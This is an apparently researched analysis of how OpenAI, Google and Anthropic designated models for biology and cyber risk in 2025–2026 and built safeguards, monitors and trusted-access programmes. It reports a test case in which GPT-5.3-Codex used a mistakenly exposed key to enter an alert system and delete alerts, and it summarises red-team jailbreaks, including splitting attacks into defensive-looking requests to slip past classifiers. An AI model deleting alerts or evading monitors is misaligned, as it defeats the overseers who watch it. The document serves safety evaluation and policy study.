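### Parallel computation and the readiness argument

gpt-5-thinking-pro is gpt-5-thinking with a setting that runs computation in parallel while it answers. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High with or without this setting.

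OpenAI still tested the pro version's biology capabilities, because parallel computation can raise scores and the model was already close to the High threshold. For ordinary safety checks, such as whether the model produces hateful or illegal content, it treated the results for gpt-5-thinking as strong proxies and did not rerun the checks on the pro version. This seems reasonable, since extra computation probably won't make a model produce much more of that content but could push its capabilities past a threshold.

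The two offerings share both their weights and their designation, so OpenAI has no gap to justify.

OpenAI said it designated gpt-5-thinking primarily to make sure the organisation was ready for future, possibly more capable, updates to the model. As with ChatGPT agent, it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, and said it remained "on the cusp".

This reason concerns OpenAI's own preparations and is sensible as far as it goes. A company that waits for proof before it puts its monitoring, review team and rules for API customers in place will be using them for the first time on a model that needs them. Starting early lets it find the faults while the stakes are lower. But the argument would apply about equally well to any model near the threshold that a developer meant to keep improving, so the designation is weak evidence of how gpt-5-thinking compared with the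 models already on sale.

### How gpt-5-thinking compared with o3

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that had tested ChatGPT agent, ran gpt-5-thinking and o3 ten times each on the same question sets and reported the means with standard deviations.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 41.4% ± 1.7 | 42.0% ± 0.9 | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% ± 3.2 | 58.3% ± 2.1 | 30.8% |
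| World-Class Biology | 47.6% ± 2.9 | 44.1% ± 3.3 | None reported |

Both models beat the experts easily, and neither is consistently ahead of the other. The results were similar on longer tasks. With the helpful-only versions, SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking slightly weaker than o3 on two evaluations, slightly stronger on one, and almost identical on a long virology design task (0.825 versus 0.830). People who tested the two models by hand also judged them broadly similar.

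OpenAI's own tests gave similar results, and o3 still scored highest on the questions about know-how that specialists rarely write down. OpenAI had also built a new test, with three questions on each of 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online. On that test, gpt-5-thinking came first, one percentage point ahead of o3.

gpt-5-thinking performed about as well as o3 on these biology tests but did better on software tasks. METR estimated that it could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3.

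In SecureBio's results, the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9% on the human pathogens test, well below the 53.7% of the version with safety training. The helpful-only o3 also scored lower, at 46.0% compared with 58.3%. The two gpt-5-thinking versions date from different points in July, so part of that gap may come from other changes. Still, training away refusals can apparently damage a model's knowledge, so a developer that tested only the helpful-only version could underestimate the capabilities of the one it sells.

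OpenAI designated gpt-5-thinking as High but not its predecessor, o3, although their biology scores were nearly equal. Such a split would normally reflect a capability gap. The readiness argument can explain the difference, since OpenAI expected to update gpt-5-thinking and had already replaced o3 as its main reasoning model. But it does not address the risk from o3 itself, which OpenAI still listed among its live models.

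OpenAI applied stricter protections to gpt-5-thinking than to o3, although o3 was if anything slightly less safe without them. On difficult prompts written by biologists trying to draw out forbidden answers, safety training alone kept o3's responses safe 82.9% of the time and gpt-5-thinking's 92.1%, so o3 gave unsafe responses more than twice as often. On risky prompts resembling real traffic, the figures were 89.9% and 95.7%. Red teamers who compared the two models' answers to bioweapons questions judged gpt-5-thinking safer in 60% of cases. These scores leave out the monitor that OpenAI ran on o3's traffic, so they overstate the real risk from o3.

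### The designation reaches the API

ChatGPT agent had been available only through OpenAI's own product. GPT-5 was the first release in which OpenAI offered a model designated High through the API, and this changed what the safeguards had to do.

A ChatGPT account usually belongs to the person typing the questions, so OpenAI can ban that person. An API account belongs to a developer whose app may have thousands of users. When a dangerous request comes through that account, OpenAI cannot easily tell whether it came from the developer or from a user acting without the developer's knowledge. Banning the account would affect everyone who uses the app, but doing nothing would let the person responsible continue.

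In response, OpenAI added a field called safety_identifier, which developers can attach to each request to distinguish their end users. For example, a company with a study-help app could give each of its 50,000 students a code. If one student keeps asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous, OpenAI can link the requests to that student's code, send the case to its automated and human reviewers, and reject all future requests with that code without affecting the other students.

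The field was optional at launch. When OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it recommends that the developer start using the field, and may revoke access if the developer refuses. OpenAI may hold back answers to users it has flagged until the monitor has checked them. In other cases the monitor may run while the model is writing and cut the answer off partway.

Developers supply the identifiers themselves, so someone who set up an API account to get weapons help could invent a new one for every request. OpenAI therefore also looks for signs that a developer is trying to get around the safeguards, and can delay answers, suspend access or close the account. It may ask developers for payment or identity details, and can block or restrict those who do not provide them. OpenAI describes most of these measures as things it "may" do, which lets it respond in proportion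 but makes it hard for outsiders to know how often it acts.

Some business customers have contracts under which OpenAI does not keep the model's outputs. OpenAI said it still screens these outputs for biological and chemical risk and can act on what it finds. This is a reasonable compromise, but it probably weakens one part of the safety argument. OpenAI expects a real attacker to need weeks or months of questioning, and a reviewer would normally look back through old answers to recognise such a slow pattern.

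OpenAI used the same monitoring models as for ChatGPT agent and did not test them again by themselves, so the miss rate on hard cases carried over. It did test the API as a whole:

- Nineteen people with PhDs in biology spent ten days and about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks. They reported 46, and OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for a weapon. It said the monitor would have blocked all three.
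- FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the API over one week. It found one possible way past the monitoring, but the answers that came through were much worse.
- Participants on a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company, made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality reports of jailbreaks, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI checked 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. It put the other two down to errors in its grading.

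The UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the monitor, did better than any of them. It found several jailbreaks that defeated the model's own training without making its answers worse, and one that got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was still patching that one when it published the system card. OpenAI argued that in practice, anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many flags and lost their account before succeeding. That is plausible for a single persistent user in ChatGPT, but less certain for a developer who controls the identifiers and can spread the work across them.

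Because OpenAI attached the designation to the model, the safeguards also cover any harness that a developer builds around gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI planned to include gpt-5-thinking and the mini model in the trusted-access programme it had announced alongside ChatGPT agent.

### The fast models after GPT-5

OpenAI's fast models stayed outside the High designation for about nine months. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) introduced the fast model under a new name, Instant. OpenAI said that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology and chemistry, without distinguishing between the two models. In May 2026, however, it called GPT-5.5 Instant the first Instant model that it had treated as High, so GPT-5.1 Instant and the Instant models released between the two must have been outside the designation. These included GPT-5.3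 Instant, released in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a safety approach largely the same as for GPT-5.2 Instant.

The distinction between fast and reasoning models became harder to defend with GPT-5.1, because GPT-5.1 Instant, the fast model, automatically reasoned before some responses. It still differed from GPT-5.1 Thinking in how much it reasoned and how it had been trained.

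OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published on 5 May, reports a change in approach. OpenAI treated the new model as High in both biology and cybersecurity and switched on the matching safeguards. ChatGPT runs GPT-5.5 Instant at low reasoning effort, so the model does little thinking before each answer. OpenAI based the cybersecurity designation on tests at "xhigh", a setting that uses much more computation and is not available to ordinary users of the model.

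At that setting, GPT-5.5 Instant passed 10 of 13 simulated attacks on computer networks. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the reasoning version, passed 12, and the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI already treated as High, passed 9. OpenAI concluded that Instant closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking and should have the same rating, even though Instant was much weaker than GPT-5.5 Thinking at long tasks.

This is close to designating the weights. The product people use is probably less capable than it was in testing, but OpenAI could raise the reasoning effort at any time, and a thief with a copy of the weights could do so immediately. The drawback is that people who ask quick questions come under cyber monitoring because of what the model could do in a mode they cannot select. OpenAI accepted this drawback in May 2026, whereas in August 2025 it had treated the fast and reasoning models differently.

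OpenAI gave no comparable explanation for biology, and the results don't suggest an obvious one. On a test based on unpublished laboratory procedures, GPT-5.5 Instant scored below the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4% and below the other models OpenAI compared it with. On questions about unwritten know-how, it narrowly passed the expert consensus of 80%, but only if OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. A cautious company might still choose High on this evidence, particularly when the rest of the family already had that rating.

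Relying on its training alone, GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessors on some of OpenAI's artificial biology prompts, so OpenAI reran the prompts with the automated monitors on. Performance improved significantly.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extended the same treatment to a whole family of models. OpenAI treated Sol (its flagship), Terra (a cheaper model) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest) as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities. In under a year, OpenAI had gone from giving sibling models different designations to giving them the same designation with different safeguards. The newer approach removes the need to decide whether a small model narrowly meets the threshold, so discussion can focus on whether Luna's safeguards suit its capabilities.

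### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google had already treated a reasoning setting separately when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, six days before GPT-5. Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 for hard problems in science, mathematics and programming. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says it uses parallel thinking to test several hypotheses at once.

Deep Think was more than a setting, and a customer could not get it just by running Gemini 2.5 Pro, the family's standard high-end model, for longer. Google gave Deep Think further reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score, using data on multi-step problems and theorem proving. It also had access to a selected collection of good solutions to mathematical problems. Under the sorting test, Deep Think and Pro are therefore siblings with different findings.

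Google published four comparisons between them, none of which allowed tools.

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deep Think | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions across many subjects) | 21.6% | 34.8% | 13.2 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 31.6% | 60.7% | 29.1 |
| AIME 2025 (a mathematics contest for American school pupils) | 88.0% | 99.2% | 11.2 |
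| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 74.2% | 87.6% | 13.4 |

Google reported Deep Think's Olympiad score from a single attempt, but Pro's score was the best of 32 attempts. Pro had therefore already benefited somewhat from repetition, yet it reached only about half of Deep Think's score. This suggests that much of Deep Think's gain came from extra training or a better way of combining parallel lines of thought. However, this is one contest with six problems, and the result depends on how the best attempt was picked. Google did not publish the experiment that would separate the two causes, which is to run Deep Think's parallel method on Pro's weights.

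Google's framework called for a new assessment of any model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. Google judged that Deep Think was such a model and ran its full set of safety tests on it.

The finding that changed was the one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google concluded that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge, in certain scenarios and at certain stages, to reach the alert threshold for its first CBRN capability level, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that threshold. Under Google's framework at the time, a model reached the capability level itself if it could significantly help someone with few resources carry out scientific procedures, and so substantially increase their ability to cause a mass-casualty event.

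The main evidence came from eight experts inside Google and seven outside it, who worked through selected attack scenarios with Deep Think, covering every step a person with few resources would have to take. Google then asked them how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought it gave substantial uplift in some parts of the process compared with searching the web.

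Deep Think also scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on Google's multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry. Its written answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate, but it did not consistently get through all the steps where an attacker would be stuck. In interim results, outside testers similarly found answers that were specific and sometimes usable, but mixed with errors that only an expert would notice. Such errors are a serious obstacle for the unskilled person the threshold describes.

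The expert exercise is limited evidence for separating Deep Think from Pro, because the experts compared Deep Think with web searches rather than with Pro. Google says that it ran this in-depth exercise "additionally" for Deep Think, which suggests that Pro did not go through it. Pro might also have produced some uplift over web searches. Deep Think's higher test scores make it likely that it was better at biology, but Google did not show that the expert exercise would have come out differently for Pro.

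Deep Think, like Pro before it, reached the alert threshold for help with high-impact cyberattacks but not the critical level. It solved all 13 of Google's medium-difficulty hacking challenges, which no earlier Gemini model had done, but only 3 of the 13 hardest. So the extra thinking that helped so much on Olympiad mathematics did not substantially improve autonomous hacking, where the model has to act in many steps.

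For CBRN, Google did not decide whether Deep Think had reached the critical level itself. Its summary reads "more evaluation needed". Because it could not rule the level out, it released Deep Think with added safeguards:

- filters and training that stop the model from giving help with the hard steps of an attack, backed by limits on how much anyone can use it;
- an automated system that reviews usage and flags possible misuse, with human reviewers, including weapons specialists, checking what it flags;
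- suspension of accounts in the worst cases;
- continual attempts by red teams to break these protections.

The usage review runs after the fact, which Google said makes it slower but more powerful. Google also said that it uses the results to improve its real-time defences. Like OpenAI's approach, the review relies on the assumption that building a weapon takes many interactions over a long period. Google gave no figures for how much misuse the filters or the review catch, whereas OpenAI had published recall and precision for its monitor. Google said its protection of the weights already met the level its framework required for this threshold, while OpenAI had been vaguer about this in July. Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety argument before the launch.

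Google ran the safety tests on a preliminary implementation of Deep Think. The released version used a slightly different thinking prompt and a configuration that handled long answers better. Google did not believe these changes affected its assessment, and the differences are probably small for most purposes. But given the new configuration, any error in the assessment is more likely to be an underestimate, which matters more for a product defined by extended thinking. The benchmark scores came from the Gemini app, so the published gains and safety findings describe slightly different systems.

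### How Google settled the question

In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said that it had initially been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN level, but that later analysis confirmed it had not. The report does not describe that analysis.

Google's definition of the CBRN level also changed between August and November. Under the framework it adopted in September, a model reaches the level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift in reference scenarios to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is as well as how bad it would be. For example, a model that doubles someone's one-in-a-million chance of success increases their ability considerably but adds very little expected harm. Google described the new approach as better calibrated to real-world harm. It did not say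 whether it had cleared Deep Think under the old definition or the new one, and the level looks easier to reach under the old one.

Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a test of DNA cloning, and its score on virology troubleshooting showed no statistically significant change, yet it fell below the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. Red teamers found that it offered people with low or medium resources minimal uplift over the web, mostly by saving time. Outside testers thought it might save time for people with technical training, but that it gave others little help and sometimes made things worse. These results are better reasons for a lower finding than a change of definition would be. But Google changed the model, the testing method and the threshold together, so an outsider cannot tell how much each one contributed.

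By then Google also had preliminary results from a randomised laboratory trial run by Panoplia Laboratories, in which beginners attempted physical tasks in a biological threat scenario, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Google said that its evidence as a whole, including these results, did not show that Gemini 3 Pro would give the kind of help the threshold describes. The trial is closer to the real threat than any set of questions, but the Gemini model it tested was 2.5 Pro, not Deep Think.

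## Coding products and restricted versions, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, OpenAI gave its biology designations first to an agent and then to a reasoning model. In cybersecurity, it gave its first High designation to a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, and gave one to a general-purpose model a month later.

Codex is OpenAI's agent for programmers. It reads and edits a codebase, runs commands and checks the results, either on the user's computer or in an isolated container that OpenAI hosts. OpenAI trains versions of its models to run in Codex, so a Codex model is closely related to the general model of the same generation, as ChatGPT agent was to o3.

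### The Codex models of late 2025

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do that by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful software flaws.

OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, after extra training that taught it a more human coding style. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, like GPT-5, and judged it better at hacking than its predecessors but still below High in cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity, but said it expected models to reach that threshold soon. GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 adapted for coding, was significantly better at hacking, but OpenAI still rated it below High.

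### How GPT-5.3-Codex reached High

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company draws the line. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills. It tests each skill with a benchmark:

- finding advanced flaws that an attacker can exploit, tested with professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles;
- carrying an attack through from start to finish, tested on Cyber Range, a set of 15 scenarios in simulated networks, where a model passes a scenario if any of 16 attempts succeeds;
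- working consistently enough to attack at scale or avoid notice, tested with CVE-Bench, which OpenAI ran on 34 real flaws in web applications, with three attempts at each.

OpenAI sets a "canary threshold" on each of the three benchmarks, and a model that misses any of them stays below High. If a model passes all three, OpenAI concludes only that it cannot rule High out, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and less clutter than a real network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI designated it High as a precaution.

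| Model | Cyber Range scenarios passed | CVE-Bench | Cyber designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 of 15 | 87% | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 of 15 | 90% | High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11 of 15 | 86% | High |

OpenAI does not publish the canary thresholds. It said that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the "operational consistency" required for High. But on CVE-Bench, OpenAI's benchmark for consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking, which passed, differed by only about one attempt out of 102. OpenAI may have been referring to Cyber Range, where the difference is large, but outsiders cannot check this.

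Some of GPT-5.3-Codex's successes on Cyber Range were clearly new. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy of the program, work out its flaw and break in. Earlier models had done this only when testers gave them the necessary memory addresses. In another scenario, after setting off too many alerts to finish the task, the model found a key in a log that OpenAI had exposed by mistake, used it to enter the alert system and deleted the alerts.

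Outside test results were more mixed. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 86% of its network attack challenges and 72% of its vulnerability challenges. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model rated below High, scored 100% and 80%. The comparison is rough because Irregular used its own harness for GPT-5.2 Thinking and Codex's command-line harness for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the long, multi-stage attacks in the CyScenarioBench test. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the precautionary High rating as a "conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds may trigger.

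The designation rests on the model as well as the harness. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief Asia. That training is in the weights, so it would help a user in any harness.

### What happened to flagged requests

OpenAI sorts security requests into three classes. Low-risk dual use covers teaching and ordinary security work. High-risk dual use covers work such as complex exploitation and large-scale scanning. The third class, harmful actions, includes writing working malware or stealing credentials from someone else's system. A two-stage monitor, built like the one for ChatGPT agent, classifies exchanges.

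For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sent some of the high-risk traffic that the monitor flagged to a less capable model instead of blocking it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* documentation page for Codex users identifies that model as GPT-5.2. A programmer flagged by mistake would still get an answer, though a weaker one. This mattered because false alarms were common. On a deliberately hard test set, the monitor caught 88.8% of the dangerous answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous.

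Rerouting an attacker to GPT-5.2 would achieve little if that model could do nearly as much damage as GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's tests show a wide gap between the two generations, but in Irregular's shorter challenges GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside the model. By default, anyone who logged in could use the model's full abilities while OpenAI watched for misuse. People who often did high-risk dual-use work had to verify their identity through the programme to keep those abilities. The programme is meant for people such as penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, and analysts who take malware apart. Members who frequently ask for help with harmful actions can still lose access.

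Red teamers spent 1,375 hours trying to find universal jailbreaks for the monitor and found six complete ones. In a separate exercise, they found 132 dangerous items that it failed to block. The UK AI Security Institute wrote a single-message jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts allowed, it worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that someone who finds one can still lose their account.

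### GPT-5.4 Thinking and the general model

There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, so GPT-5.2 Thinking remained OpenAI's general reasoning model until March. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presents its successor as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. GPT-5.4 Thinking roughly matched GPT-5.3-Codex, which was trained for long programming tasks. It did slightly worse on Cyber Range and CVE-Bench but solved 5 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, while GPT-5.3-Codex solved none.

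OpenAI carried over the designation, the threat model, the three classes of request, the monitor's design and the trusted access programme from the coding product, but dropped the rerouting. It now blocks individual messages when its classifiers detect harmful intent, though this depends on the surface and the type of customer.

| Where the request arrives | What OpenAI does about high-risk cyber content |
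|---|---|
| A surface where OpenAI keeps no data, from a user outside trusted access | Blocks the message |
| A surface where OpenAI keeps data | Monitors use and acts against malicious users afterwards |
| An account that passes a threshold for flagged content | Analyses the account further, and may warn, restrict or ban the user |

The customers in the first two rows have the strongest privacy terms but face the most immediate blocking, probably because OpenAI can investigate a suspicious account only if it has stored data to review. On surfaces with stored data, the approach resembles the one for biology, where OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months of questions. That assumption is weaker for hacking, because a person who wants one working exploit might get it in a single session, before anyone reviews the account. On every surface, though, OpenAI trains the model to refuse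 requests with harmful intent.

The card's wording also affects how to read the July 2025 decision about ChatGPT agent. OpenAI writes that it is treating "this launch" as High in biology, and elsewhere that it is treating GPT-5.4 Thinking itself as High. It also used "launch" and "model" interchangeably for GPT-5.3-Codex. "Launch" seems to be OpenAI's usual wording, so it is weak evidence that the company ever meant to designate a product rather than the model inside it.

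Twelve days later, OpenAI added the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to the same card and rated it below High in every category. For biology, it argued that the mini model was about as capable as GPT-5, and that GPT-5 had not reached High after all. It based that on a randomised trial in which beginners with access to AI models completed the main laboratory workflow slightly less often than beginners with only the internet (5.2% compared with 6.6%). For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave no argument, only two scores close to the larger model's, 81% against 88% on the capture-the-flag puzzles and 83% against 86% on CVE-Bench. It published no Cyber Range result for the mini model, so readers cannot tell which canary threshold it missed.

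### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to the partners in Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend critical software, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. In June it released its next model as two products with the same weights and the same price. It offered the public Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, and gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which lacked some of them.

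| Version | Who can use it | Which of the new safeguards Anthropic lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone | None |
| Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners | Vetted defenders of important software | Cybersecurity |
| Mythos 5 for biologists (planned at launch) | A small number of selected researchers | Biology and chemistry |

In its launch announcement, Anthropic describes the version for biologists once as Mythos 5 and once as Fable 5 with the biology safeguards removed. Both descriptions are accurate because the names refer to the same model weights with different sets of safeguards.

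The main extra safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities by distillation. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app notifies the user. OpenAI had tried similar rerouting and dropped it in March. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and gives the reason, but developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, and at launch they sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. Anthropic estimated that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

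Anthropic also requires business customers to let it keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, on its own platforms and other companies', to detect attacks spread over many requests. This requirement ended a type of privacy option that complicates OpenAI's safeguards.

A fourth classifier covers work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic first planned to weaken Fable 5's answers in this area without telling the user. According to thezvi's newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic replaced this plan within 48 hours, after an angry reaction, with the same visible switch to Opus 4.8. When a product openly declines a task, people can find another way to do it, which they have no reason to do if the product quietly does the task badly.

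Anthropic suspended access to both the public and restricted versions soon after launch and later restored it. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software vendor Bike4Mind and a weak source, dates the suspension to 12 June and attributes it to a US government export-control directive.

### What Anthropic found with the safeguards off

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions reports most of its dangerous-capability results for Mythos 5 or a helpful-only version, since those show what the weights can do. Under Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the few experts who could develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capability. It concluded that the model falls short of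 CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models and said that the unprotected model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. Graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But six teams is a small sample, and every team had the model, so the exercise does not show how the non-specialists would have done without it. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, none of the five teams produced a plan without critical gaps.

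In cybersecurity, Anthropic puts Mythos 5 in the lower of its two risk tiers, for models that help with attacks but still need people to run large ones. But it scored far above Opus 4.8. In one test, the model receives crashes that Anthropic had already found in the Firefox browser and must turn one into a working exploit. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 22. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 took over a simulated company network from start to finish in 6 of 10 attempts.

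Anthropic did not publish matching cyber scores for Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers triggered consistently across the tests, so Opus 4.8 did the work instead, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Fable 5 can therefore work on an attack for some time before it is stopped, although the announcement says it made no progress on the tests Anthropic ran with blocking switched on.

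Someone with access to Fable 5 who defeats the classifiers gets Mythos 5's abilities. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. However, the UK AI Security Institute found a way within a few hours to get answers to single hacking questions, and about two days later could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. It had not reliably completed a long attack. The classifiers also do not protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic said that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's biology abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

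### The 5.1 versions

Anthropic kept the arrangement for its next model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, states that the two share "identical model weights". Vetted life scientists can get Mythos 5.1 with relaxed biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned to give vetted security workers a similar version.

A third product, Claude Security, also runs on the Mythos configuration. It scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review, and it is open to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Those customers benefit from Mythos 5.1's skill but cannot give it arbitrary instructions. By limiting the model to a defensive task, the harness presumably provides some of the protection that classifiers provide in Fable 5.1.

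Anthropic again judged that the model, Mythos 5.1, had CB-1 capability and fell short of CB-2, with some uncertainty. It kept the model in the lower cyber tier but said the model was getting closer to the upper tier, where models run attacks by themselves and develop new methods. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts.

Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards are narrower than Fable 5's. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. When a classifier triggers, most surfaces still switch to Opus 4.8, even though the newer Opus 5 was available. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test, so switching to the older model is also a safeguard.

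Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a working exploit from it alone. In 10 of the 11 possible breaks they reported, they had split an attack into smaller requests that looked defensive or educational and that Anthropic's rules allow. OpenAI had listed the same weakness among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex. A filter that judges one request at a time can't fully fix this weakness, which is one argument for Anthropic's 30-day record of traffic.

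### Astra, and the sorting test

In September 2026 OpenAI applied its Critical designation for cybersecurity to GPT-6 Astra as a model. It limited Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of testers and released a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. A product-level designation would have made little sense because Critical requires safeguards while a model is still in development, before any product exists.

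| Pair | Weights | Cyber findings | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking | Siblings | High and below High | High safeguards on the coding model |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 mini | Siblings | High and below High | High safeguards on the larger model |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Identical | The same, from tests of the shared weights | Stricter on Fable 5 |
| Astra's public and tester versions | Presented as one model | The same (Critical) | Stricter on the public version |

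None of these pairs has identical weights but different designations, which would be the hardest arrangement to justify. OpenAI also documented the two sibling pairs better than ChatGPT agent and o3, publishing cyber scores for both models in each pair. GPT-5.3-Codex clearly outscored its sibling on OpenAI's own tests. The case for designating GPT-5.4 mini differently from its sibling is weaker, and OpenAI later treated the whole GPT-5.6 family as High, which suggests that it stopped relying on such narrow distinctions.

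Developers have therefore moved towards making one finding for each model and applying different safeguards to different products, and Anthropic's pairs are the clearest examples. OpenAI has changed less than it seems, because its Codex designations already applied to models with their own training, and its references to launches probably never meant much. Some findings are still about products, such as Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 adds no hacking capability beyond that of Opus 4.8, which holds only as long as the classifiers work.

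## Designating a release as a precaution

OpenAI's High ratings for ChatGPT agent, gpt-5-thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex were all precautionary. In each case, OpenAI could not show that the release had reached the threshold but would not rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards. To a user, a precautionary designation can look the same as a confirmed finding, such as OpenAI's announcement that Astra met the Critical threshold. Unlike a confirmed finding, it doesn't commit the developer to a claim about what the model can do, and the developer can lift it if further testing is reassuring.

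An alert is weaker than either. When Gemini 3 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattack, the alert called for a closer assessment but not for a particular set of protections.

A developer can also add a safeguard that no threshold requires. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold for models that can fully automate entry-level AI research. Only models past that threshold needed a written case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, because it was finding the threshold harder to rule out with confidence. Like a precautionary designation, this decision came from doubt, but it added one document rather than everything the policy required for a designated model.

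Anthropic's policy in 2025 required some precaution. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had to raise its safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if it had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The same announcement presents the decision on Claude Opus 4 as caution that the policy "allows". Both descriptions can be true, since Anthropic chose to act before it had finished its assessment, but until it finished, its policy also called for stronger safeguards.

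### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, its first use of that level, and its baseline ASL-2 protections to Sonnet 4. The relevant threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

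After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to give its next and most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It made this decision before it had the new model's test results. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them, and to start finding their faults.

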